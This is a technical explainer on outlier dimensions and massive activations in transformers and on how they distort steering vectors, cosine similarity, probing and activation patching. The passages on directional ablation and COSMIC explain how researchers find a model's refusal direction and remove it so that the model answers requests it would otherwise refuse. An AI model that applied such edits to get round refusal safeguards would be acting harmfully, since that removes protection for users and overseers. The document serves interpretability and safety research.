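# How outlier dimensions interfere with activation steering and representation editing

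## Outlier dimensions, and the ways researchers read and edit activations

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Most of the numbers are small and roughly similar in size. But in most models that researchers have examined, the same few positions in the list hold values tens to thousands of times larger than the rest, whatever the text is about. Engineers who compress models ran into these outlier dimensions early, because rounding a list to eight bits works badly when one entry is enormous. Outlier dimensions also matter to people who study or control a model through its internal state, who average the lists, measure angles between them, add vectors to them and delete directions from them. Each of these operations sums over all positions, so a few enormous terms can outweigh thousands of small ones.

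### The residual stream and its normalisation

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. No layer overwrites it. Each one computes a correction and adds it on:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, and F covers the layer's attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Each of its coordinates is a dimension (many papers say channel or feature). An activation is either a single value or the whole vector of values at one layer and token. LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 4,096 dimensions.

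A layer works on a rescaled copy of the vector. The usual rescaling step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √( (1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ² )

Here d is the number of dimensions, and γᵢ is a weight the model learns for each dimension. (LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the vector's own mean.) The residual stream keeps its unscaled values.

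The divisor is calculated from all dimensions, so one huge entry changes what the layer receives in every other dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B at about 2,557 and −1,507 on average, where the median size is about 0.2. In a vector with both, those two entries bring the root mean square to about 46. An ordinary value of 0.2 then becomes about 0.004 before the learned weight is applied. Without the two entries, and with everything else at 0.2, it would become 1. So at such a token the layer receives two large numbers and thousands of near-zeros, almost regardless of the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also reports that normalisation turns these tokens into sparse, nearly constant inputs in the Llama and Qwen model families.

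### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Researchers use "outlier" for two different things. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) described the older one in *LLM.int8()*, while trying to run models in 8-bit arithmetic. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 such values, all in six dimensions. They appeared in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. Setting the outlier dimensions (never more than seven) to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

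The thresholds are practical choices. Compression stopped hurting the models once values above 6.0 were handled separately, and the two percentages are set so that the smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, has exactly one outlier. A cut-off of 6.0 may not mean the same thing in a model whose ordinary values are several times larger. Nearly all these dimensions take only positive or only negative values, so their averages are far from zero and the activation vectors for unrelated texts share a large common part.

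A massive activation is a single value, not a whole dimension. Sun and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 values at a given layer, and at most four of them qualify. These occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant up to layer 30, and then fade.

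When Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 criterion to the same model, they found 10 outlier dimensions, and neither 1415 nor 2533 was among them. In the larger LLaMA2-13B they found 25, again with no overlap. The different definitions explain much of the lack of overlap. Two tokens in a text of 4,096 make up 0.05% of positions, far short of the required 6%, so a dimension that is large only at those tokens cannot qualify. The result also shows that 1415 and 2533 look unremarkable at most other tokens.

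A researcher who records activations at the last token of a prompt will usually find outlier dimensions but no massive activations. One who averages over every token, or edits the first position, has to deal with both. Papers do not use the two terms consistently, and some call any single value above 6 an "outlier", so readers need to check which tokens a study measured.

### How far models differ

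Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded the largest activation at every layer of several models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations peaked near 8,000 in the middle layers. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, they reached only 30 to 40, in the final layers. One or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance at the middle layers of models with large peaks there, while it takes hundreds in models without such peaks.

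That contrast is partly real and probably partly a result of where the activations were measured. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured a peak of about 300 at the first token of Llama-3.1-8B, which appears to be the same model that Li and Subramani list as Llama 3.1 8B. Li and Subramani took activations at chosen words inside sentences. Llama's tokeniser puts a special start marker in front of every text, so no word is in first position. The tokenisers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia normally add no marker, so a word that opens a sentence is in the position where massive activations form. Those are also the three families in which Li and Subramani saw variance collapse onto a few directions. This match suggests that token position explains part of the contrast, but does not prove it. A wide gap remains even when first tokens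 are compared, since Raman and colleagues found a peak of about 9,057 in Qwen2.5-7B, thirty times Llama's.

The start marker matters in other models too. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran a wide range of models with and without it. Google's Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B showed massive activations only when the marker was present. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed none with the marker. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, massive activations appeared at content words such as "polished" and "cold", so leaving out the first token does not always remove them.

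| Model | Largest value | Dimensions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | about 2,600 | 1415, 2533 | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | about 1,260 | 2100, 4743 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | about 7,100 | 2070, 3398 | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first token | about 300 | 788, 1384 | Raman and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, at words | 30 to 40 | not given | Li and Subramani |
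| Qwen2.5-7B, first token | about 9,060 | 458, 2570 | Raman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, at words | about 8,000 | not given | Li and Subramani |
| OLMo-2-7B | no massive activations | none | Owen and colleagues |

Gemma 3 is the extreme case. Its activations exceed the largest number that float16, a common 16-bit format, can hold, so they become infinite and training breaks down. Owen and colleagues give this limit as 65,536, but the exact maximum is 65,504, as stated in Unsloth's *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025), a first-hand account by a company that makes fine-tuning software. Unsloth reports the overflow in every model size from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The remedy is to keep activations in bfloat16, which is less precise but can hold numbers up to about 10³⁸. The number format is therefore the first thing to check when editing Gemma 3's activations.

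### Where the outliers come from

In theory, a transformer's residual stream should have no special dimensions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, explains why. Layers read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole stream at random, undo the rotation inside every weight matrix, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. A feature should therefore spread over all d dimensions, with about 1/√d of its size in each (1/64 when d is 4,096). The values in one vector should then look like draws from a bell curve, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher. It fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations, so the heavy tails are tied to the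 model's original axes.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that has a single learned scale, and rounding errors did not explain them either. That left Adam, the standard training algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights straight along the gradient, so rotating the coordinates changes nothing. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's own gradient size, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion about Adam provisional because they had not trained a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus did so in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories once with Adam and once with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed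 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. One tiny model would not be enough to justify their word "conclusively", but *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports the same pattern in GPT-2 models: a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also scales each weight's step separately) and about 3 with SGD.

The learned weights γ in the normalisation step can also add outlier dimensions, in the rescaled copy of the residual stream that enters a layer. Raman and colleagues compared vectors before and after normalisation and found that dividing by the standard deviation added no outlier dimensions, while multiplying by γ added many. When they replaced the responsible weights with the average weight, the number of outlier dimensions dropped. This is compatible with the single-scale experiments, in which outliers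 survived without any per-dimension weights, because those experiments looked at the residual stream itself. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), models also learn small γ for the residual stream's outlier dimensions, which shrinks them before the layer uses them. A large value in the stream therefore does not necessarily have a large influence on the next layer, and a steering vector that looks dominated by one dimension may act mostly through others.

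Adam explains why large values line up with single dimensions, but not why a model would produce a value of 2,500. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that in LLaMA2-7B, unusually large weights in layer 2's feed-forward network drive a few neurons to extremes, and the network's output matrix channels these into dimensions 1415 and 2533. Values of opposite sign cancel them in the last layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) ties the trigger to the value of one particular channel. An and colleagues explain the purpose of massive activations by pointing to the softmax in attention, which forces each token's attention weights to add up to one. A token with a massive activation draws much of that attention and passes on little, so other tokens can attend to it when they need no update. Deleting the massive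 values therefore wrecks some models, though it barely harms others.

### Training models with fewer outliers

If training produces the outliers, changing how models are trained should prevent them, and recent work partly supports this. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which replaces Adam with an optimiser called Muon and makes other changes. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens had no extreme outliers. Muon updates a weight matrix as a whole and has no preferred axes, but according to the survey, Muon alone is not enough to prevent outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared optimisers by the ratio of the largest value to the median. Muon gave the lowest ratio, and higher learning rates raised the ratio under every optimiser.

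Changes to the architecture or the weights can also help. Owen and colleagues retrained a one-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. The ordinary version's largest activation was 1,416, and its accuracy averaged 50.3% on standard tasks. Replacing normalisation with a squashing function (Dynamic Tanh) cut the peak to 47, with accuracy at 49.9%. Limiting the variance of the weights during training (Target Variance Rescaling) cut the peak to 235 and raised accuracy to 52.5%. Giving attention an extra built-in token to attend to, which had worked for GPT-2, left the peak at 1,512.

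These results also show a weakness in the usual definition of massive activations, which compares the peak with the median. With weight-variance control, the median fell to 0.2, so the much smaller peak of 235 is over 1,000 times the median and still counts as massive. With the extra token, the median rose to 3.1, so the peak of 1,512 is only about 490 times the median and doesn't count, even though it is still very large. It therefore helps to know the peak and the median separately when editing activations.

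*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that outliers are useful to the model because a large value lets it scale down everything else through the normalisation step. Removing normalisation eliminates the outliers but harms performance or stability. Adding learned gates that do the scaling explicitly reduces the outliers without this harm. These remedies all apply during training, so a researcher with an existing Llama or Qwen model has to work around its outliers.

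### Steering, ablation, probing and patching

The main tools for reading and editing activations have simple formulas. The numerical examples here come from arithmetic on the LLaMA2-7B values above, not from experiments.

A steering vector v is a vector that one adds to activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. After the addition, RMSNorm divides the result by its root mean square, so the same v has very different effects at different tokens. At a token where the root mean square is 46, the next layer receives v divided by about 46.

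The commonest way to obtain v is the difference in means. One runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, A and B, and subtracts the average activations:

v = μ_A − μ_B

Li and Subramani subtract the average activation of past-tense verbs from that of "-ing" forms and add the result at a word like "jumped". The subtraction removes a constant outlier of any size, but variation between texts can still leave a difference. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 141. With 100 texts in each set, chance alone leaves a difference of about 20 in that dimension (141 × √(2/100)), compared with roughly 0.04 in a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.3. This applies when the vector comes from first tokens and those tokens differ. If every text opens with the same start marker, the first activation is identical and the difference is exactly zero.

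Directional ablation removes whatever an activation contains along one direction. With r̂ the direction scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Safety researchers ablate the refusal direction, which is the difference in mean activations between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. After ablation, a model may comply with requests it would have refused. An outlier dimension can affect the result through the dot product. Suppose r̂ has a component of 0.1 in dimension 1415 and the activation there is 2,557. That dimension alone adds 256 to the dot product, so the formula subtracts an extra 256 times r̂ from the vector. Most of that subtraction falls in ordinary dimensions, where the vector's combined length is only about 13 if each activation is 0.2.

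A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the dimensions, w · h + b, and detects a property from the result: whether a noun is plural, say, or whether a statement is deceptive. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it. Li and Subramani fit their probes by ridge regression,

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where the rows of X are activations, Y holds the correct labels, and λ penalises large weights. The penalty treats dimensions unequally. One whose values vary a thousand times as much needs a weight only a thousandth the size for the same effect on the answer, so it escapes the penalty almost entirely, and the probe leans towards it whether or not it carries the cleaner signal.

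Activation patching tests what an activation causes. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy the activation at a chosen layer and token from one run into the other, and observe how the output changes. Massive activations are nearly constant, so replacing one with another should change little. But in LLaMA2-7B they also appear at the first full stop. If the first full stop is at different positions in the two texts, a patch can copy a value in the thousands onto a token that had none, or overwrite one that was there.

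Researchers can correct for outlier dimensions in several ways. Mean-centring subtracts the average activation before activations are compared. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, (hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, and whitening removes correlations between dimensions as well. Researchers can also mask the outlier dimensions or rescale a vector to a chosen length. The right correction depends on the kind of outlier. Standardising works well for a dimension that is large at most tokens, but badly for a massive activation. A value of 2,557 at one token in 4,096 gives its dimension a standard deviation of about 40. Dividing by 40 shrinks the dimension's ordinary values almost to zero and still leaves the massive one 64 standard deviations from the mean.

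## Cosine similarity decided by a few dimensions: the 2021 study of GPT-2, BERT and others

Researchers who steer or edit a model often compare vectors, for example to check whether two steering vectors point the same way or whether the activations for two requests are alike. They usually use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is calculated as a sum over dimensions, so the effect of an outlier dimension is easy to work out.

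### One term per dimension

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. Each dimension contributes one term, the product of the two vectors' values in that dimension, so the term is large when both values are large.

Take two unrelated vectors with 4,096 dimensions, each value +1 or −1 at random. The products mostly cancel, and the cosine is close to 0. Now give both vectors the value 200 in the same dimension. That dimension adds 40,000 to the dot product, and each vector's squared length becomes 40,000 + 4,095 = 44,095. The cosine is now about 40,000 / 44,095, or 0.91. If c is the cosine over the other 4,095 dimensions, the full cosine is

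(40,000 + 4,095c) / 44,095 ≈ 0.907 + 0.093c

Everything from "unrelated" to "identical" has to fit between 0.91 and 1.

The position of the large values matters as much as their size. If one vector has its 200 in a different dimension from the other, their cosine is at most about 0.10, even if they agree in every other dimension. In image models, outlier tokens from different pictures have very similar vectors, which *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) also attributes to their large entries being in the same channels.

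A constant outlier does less harm than you might expect from a cosine of 0.91, because the full cosine still rises with c. The most similar pairs stay the most similar, with smaller gaps between them. An outlier that varies does more harm. Suppose the large value is 200 in half of all vectors and −200 in the other half. The average cosine between random pairs is then about 0, which looks normal, but every cosine is near 0.91 or −0.91, depending only on whether the two signs match. A high average cosine and a cosine controlled by one dimension are therefore separate problems that need separate tests.

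### How few dimensions were enough

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, ran both tests on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 dimensions and 12 layers. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word one fixed vector. They drew 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and computed the average cosine similarity at each layer, called anisotropy. They then calculated each dimension's share of that average.

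For the second test they deleted the dimensions with the largest shares and computed all the cosines again. The squared correlation between old and new values gives the proportion of the original variation that survives. The final layers gave these results:

| Model | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Share from top three | Variation left without top one | Variation left without top three |
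|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

XLNet is the most extreme case. In its final layer, dimension 667 averages 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. One layer earlier, a single dimension contributes 99.6% of the average cosine similarity. In Word2Vec and GloVe, no dimension contributes more than about 11%, and over 95% of the variation in similarity remains after the top three dimensions are removed.

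A dimension can contribute most of the average cosine similarity but little of its variation. In XLNet's layer 5, one dimension supplies 70% of the average, but removing it preserves 90% of the variation, so it behaves much like a constant there. Removing only the largest outlier is risky, however. In GPT-2's final layer, removing one dimension eliminates little of the variation, while removing three eliminates most of it, probably because the three rise and fall together.

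For every transformer layer, the published results for removing three dimensions and for removing five are identical to three decimal places, which suggests that one column repeats the other by mistake. This doesn't affect the results for removing a single dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel also report that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, also depends mostly on a few dimensions. Their distance figures for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine figures exactly, so GPT-2 is better evidence. In its layer 9, removing three dimensions left 0.2% of the variation in distance.

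Earlier conclusions about these models depended on the same few dimensions. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that in the late layers of such models, a word is hardly more similar to itself in another sentence than to a random word. Timkey and van Schijndel reproduced this result. When they then deleted five dimensions per layer, the average cosine between random tokens fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model, and words were clearly similar to themselves across sentences.

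The dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which are also where massive activations form in later models. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between first tokens is above 0.99. The average for tokens in other positions is still high, at 0.62, so leaving out first tokens would have solved only part of the problem.

### Whether the model uses these dimensions

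Cosine similarity dominated by these few dimensions would still be a fair summary of a model if its predictions also depended mainly on them. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether they did by setting one dimension at a time to zero and measuring how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed, using KL divergence. They did this for every dimension in the last four layers, over 10,000 predictions.

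Zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between a dimension's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Outlier dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary dimensions did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

The 2021 test shows that a dimension's share of the cosine is a poor guide to its importance, but it doesn't show that outlier dimensions are safe to delete. Zeroing a dimension in the last few layers can disturb only the little computation that remains. The zeroing also works through the learned weights of the normalisation step, which apply after the division, so the outlier still counts towards the divisor at that step. The test could therefore miss a dimension that mattered mainly by shrinking all the others. By contrast, when Dettmers and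 colleagues zeroed up to seven outlier dimensions in a much larger model, its predictions collapsed. Researchers have since found single dimensions that other models depend on heavily.

### Corrections, checked against human judgement

To test whether a correction improves cosine similarity, Timkey and van Schijndel used four collections of word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness, 4,577 pairs in all. They built a vector for each word by averaging its activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then measured how closely the ranking of pairs by cosine matched the ranking by human ratings.

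Standardising worked best, improving agreement in every model at nearly every layer, except in the early layers of BERT. Mean-centring alone brought large gains in most cases but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The outlier dimensions in those layers vary enormously from token to token, and centring removes their average but not this variation.

They also tried "all-but-the-top", which subtracts the mean and then deletes the few directions with the most variance (here seven). It generally helped, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with human judgements. Deleting only one direction worked better for RoBERTa, but no number of deletions fixed GPT-2's final layer. The last method replaced each value with its rank within the vector, so a value of 180 counts only as the highest. This helped in all layers of all models, though often less than standardising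 or all-but-the-top.

After correction, similarity scores from the final layers matched human judgments about as well as those from the middle layers, and sometimes better. Earlier researchers had concluded that models lose general word meaning in their final layers. These results suggest the information was still there but obscured by raw cosine similarity. However, the study tested word vectors averaged over hundreds of sentences, and the correction may not work as well on steering vectors or single activations.

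### What standardising repairs and what it leaves

Subtracting each dimension's mean removes the constant part that pushes all cosines towards 1. Dividing the result by the dimension's standard deviation σᵢ gives every dimension a variance of 1. Each dimension then contributes an equal share of the average squared length across the texts used for the calculation (1/4,096 in a model with 4,096 dimensions).

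*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that centring doesn't change a steering vector computed as a difference in means, because the subtraction already removes any constant part. Only the division by σᵢ can therefore affect the cosine between two such vectors.

Standardising doesn't change the correlations between dimensions. Suppose that after standardising, every pair of the 4,096 dimensions has a correlation of 0.1. The direction in which they all rise together then has a variance of 1 + 4,095 × 0.1, or about 410. That is a tenth of the total variance, although no single dimension stands out. The cosine again depends disproportionately on whatever that direction represents. All-but-the-top can delete such a direction, and whitening, which some researchers apply before taking the cosine, scales it down.

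A drawback of standardising is that it gives a dimension that barely varies, and may carry mostly noise, as much weight as one that varies a lot.

### The same weakness in newer models

The models in the 2021 study are now outdated, but larger and more recent ones have the same problem. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models on seven datasets that test how well models judge whether two sentences are similar, are paraphrases, or imply one another. The most variable dimension accounted for 41% of the variance in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B. In most models trained specifically to produce comparable sentence vectors, it accounted for 0.5% or less.

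On the nine models where one dimension held more than 1% of the variance, comparing ranks correlated better with the correct answers than cosine similarity did, by 0.053 on average. On the other ten models, it made no difference. Deleting the ten directions with the most variance raised the cosine's correlation on the nine models from 0.324 to 0.417 and removed 87% of the best alternative measure's advantage. Deleting ten random directions removed only 10% of that advantage, so the gain comes from deleting the high-variance directions in particular. On the other ten models, deleting the high-variance directions slightly lowered the cosine's correlation because those directions carried useful information.

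Parupudi's measurements also show that a high average cosine does not reliably indicate that cosine similarity works badly. Random sentences have an average cosine of 0.70 in E5-large, a model trained for sentence comparison, which is higher than the 0.57 in Qwen2.5-7B. Cosine still works well in E5-large, where the top dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance. The share of variance in the top dimension predicted the benefit of switching from cosine to another measure much better than the average cosine did (a correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2).

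Deleting top directions helped GPT-2 in Parupudi's study but failed on GPT-2's final layer in the 2021 study. The results may disagree because the two studies used different tasks and vectors. Parupudi averaged GPT-2's activations over whole sentences, which may also inflate the 41%. A massive activation at the first token adds less to the average in longer sentences, so the dimension's average value would partly depend on sentence length.

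Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the internal vectors of 5,000 nouns in eight chat models. They first subtracted the average vector, because directions that all words share can dominate the cosine, but they did not rescale the dimensions. In one of the models, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, a highly variable dimension may still dominate the cosine after this subtraction.

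A correction also has to be applied to the vectors before their cosines are computed. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, computed cosines between vectors for 21 emotions and compared the resulting patterns across models. Five model families produced similar patterns, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, with an anisotropy of 0.997, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model, and Jeong treats its results as unreliable. Linearly rescaling its cosines afterward would not help, because that leaves the correlations unchanged. Jeong did not trace the problem to particular dimensions, so outliers are a plausible but unestablished cause.

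### COSMIC: choosing a refusal direction by cosine

Among methods for steering refusal, the one most exposed to this problem selects its direction by cosine similarity. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) starts from many candidate refusal directions, each a difference in means from one layer and token position. Earlier methods judged candidates by the text the model produced after the edit, but COSMIC uses only activations. It computes two cosine similarities between average activations for each candidate. The first measures how closely harmless requests resemble harmful ones once the direction is added, and the second measures how closely harmful requests resemble harmless ones once it is ablated. COSMIC then selects the candidate with the highest sum.

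Siu and colleagues describe no centring, standardising or other correction for outliers. The cosine measures an angle at the origin, so adding the same constant to both vectors changes it, as the step from 0 to 0.91 in the worked example shows, but doesn't change the Euclidean distance between them. Siu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they defend the cosine as suitable whether or not a model's representations are centred on zero, on the grounds that it compares directions "without requiring an origin-dependent frame".

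Siu and colleagues report no comparison with a corrected cosine, so the harm to COSMIC can only be inferred. The final ranking is probably affected less than the choice of layers. All candidates are scored on the same activations, so a constant outlier raises their scores by a similar amount and mostly narrows the gaps between them. But COSMIC computes those scores only at the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests have the lowest cosine, because refusal is assumed to be most distinct there. Suppose the ordinary dimensions give a cosine of 0.2 in two layers, but one layer also has the shared value of 200. That layer's cosine rises to about 0.93, and COSMIC would exclude it. The method also joins the chosen layers into one vector before taking the cosine, so a layer whose activations have three times the norm of another's counts nine times as much.

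In most of the eight models tested, COSMIC's directions still worked about as well as those from the output-based method. Gemma-2-27B was the exception. Siu and colleagues call its cosines between harmful and harmless requests "abnormally high", which is what a large shared component would produce. When they used plain addition and ablation, COSMIC picked a direction from the first layer, and that direction had almost no effect. But the output-based method found no usable direction in that model either, so the raw cosine probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

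*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a steering vector only when the cosine similarity between the current activation and a "condition" vector passes a threshold. Researchers search for the best threshold at each layer, which compensates for an outlier dimension whose value is constant. If the value varies with the text, the cosine similarity can cross the threshold for reasons unrelated to the condition.

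## Replacing massive activations with zero, their average or another run's values

In the 2021 study, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Zeroing massive activations near the start of a model can ruin its performance, while replacing them with their average usually has no effect. This difference matters for activation patching, which replaces values with those from another run and can give a massive activation to a token that had none.

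### Four values in LLaMA2-7B

Sun and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations (at most four in a text) to zero at the output of layer 2, where they first appear, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, below the score of about 40% expected from random guessing. In LLaMA2-13B, the same edit at layer 4 raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing an equal number of values of about median size made no difference.

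When the massive values were set to their averages over 100 other texts, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47, and its accuracy was 68.94%. So the model needs these values to be present, but doesn't need them to vary with the text. They work like the constant b in a linear function Wx + b, which affects the output but doesn't depend on x.

Attention is where the model uses this constant. For each token k, attention adds up vectors vᵢ from the tokens up to and including k, with weights pₖᵢ that sum to one. Sun and colleagues split the sum into two parts:

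outputₖ = Σ (i in C) pₖᵢvᵢ + Σ (i not in C) pₖᵢvᵢ

In LLaMA2-7B, the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to the attention output of every later token, and this vector is very similar across different texts. Setting the massive activations to their average preserves this constant contribution. Setting them to zero removes it, and the attention those tokens received shifts to other tokens, which then contribute more than they should.

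### The RMSNorm arithmetic

Normalisation makes the deletion far more disruptive than removing four numbers sounds. Take a vector with 4,096 dimensions in which one value is 1,000 and all the others are 1. Its root mean square is

√( (1,000² + 4,095) / 4,096 ) = √245.1 ≈ 15.7

After RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, the large value is about 63.9 and each of the others is 0.064. Setting the large value to zero lowers the root mean square to almost exactly 1, so each of the others is about 1 after normalization, about 15.7 times larger than before. The learned weights γ don't change this ratio, because they multiply each dimension by the same number in both cases.

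Before those weights apply, RMSNorm scales every vector to the same length, √4,096 = 64. The outlier accounted for 99.6% of the squared length, and after its deletion the ordinary dimensions account for all of it. The increase is larger in LLaMA2-7B, where deleting both massive values lowers the root mean square from about 46 to 0.2 and makes the normalized ordinary values around 230 times larger. Deleting only the larger massive value would only double them, because the remaining −1,507 keeps the root mean square at about 23.5.

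The same arithmetic shows why the average is a safe substitute. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B typically differs from its average by about 5.5%. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that massive activations at different tokens also keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. If both values in a vector are 5% too high, the divisor is 5% too high as well, so their normalised values barely change.

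Some results suggest that normalisation isn't the whole explanation. Owen and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with Dynamic Tanh in place of normalisation still concentrated its attention on the start marker, although it had no massive activations. They think this challenges the idea that normalisation sets these tokens apart. But a model trained without normalisation may learn another way to distinguish them, which is how *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* interprets its own Dynamic Tanh experiment. We therefore can't infer much from these experiments about what happens when a model that has learned to rely on massive activations loses them.

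*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that a small Llama model collapses when a few critical neurons are masked, and that removing normalisation from one layer at a time doesn't help. This is also weak evidence, because removing normalisation from a trained model is itself a large disturbance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes a more direct experiment, which removed the feed-forward output that creates the massive activation at LLaMA3-8B's start token. That token's vector was then at most twice as long as other tokens' vectors, and attention no longer concentrated on it.

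### Models that survive the deletion

Owen and colleagues repeated the replacement experiment on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations when the text began with a start marker. These are some of the perplexities on Wikipedia text with the marker present:

| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
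| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity into the thousands or beyond in six models, and by a factor of 10 to 25 in three others. In the remaining eight, perplexity rose by at most about 27% on any of the three text collections, and in some it didn't change at all. Model size and family don't predict the outcome well. For example, zeroing badly damaged Gemma-2-2B but not Gemma-2-9B.

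Owen and colleagues found no reliable indicator of which models would break. They did see a weak pattern: the damage tended to be worse in models where massive activations appear suddenly, stay flat through the middle layers and then vanish. Falcon-2-11B, whose values rise in several steps, got only slightly worse. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the experiment deletes the values only once, where they first appear, so later layers that add more can restore much of what was lost.

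Some recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, combine ordinary attention layers with "linear" ones that need less computation. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted the four largest values at the input to every ordinary attention layer in six small hybrid models, which made it harder for the models to rebuild them. Average accuracy fell by 21.9% to 63.6% relative to the unedited models. Massive activations in these hybrids peak just before each ordinary attention layer and can shrink in between, so the effect of an edit depends on the layer as well as the token.

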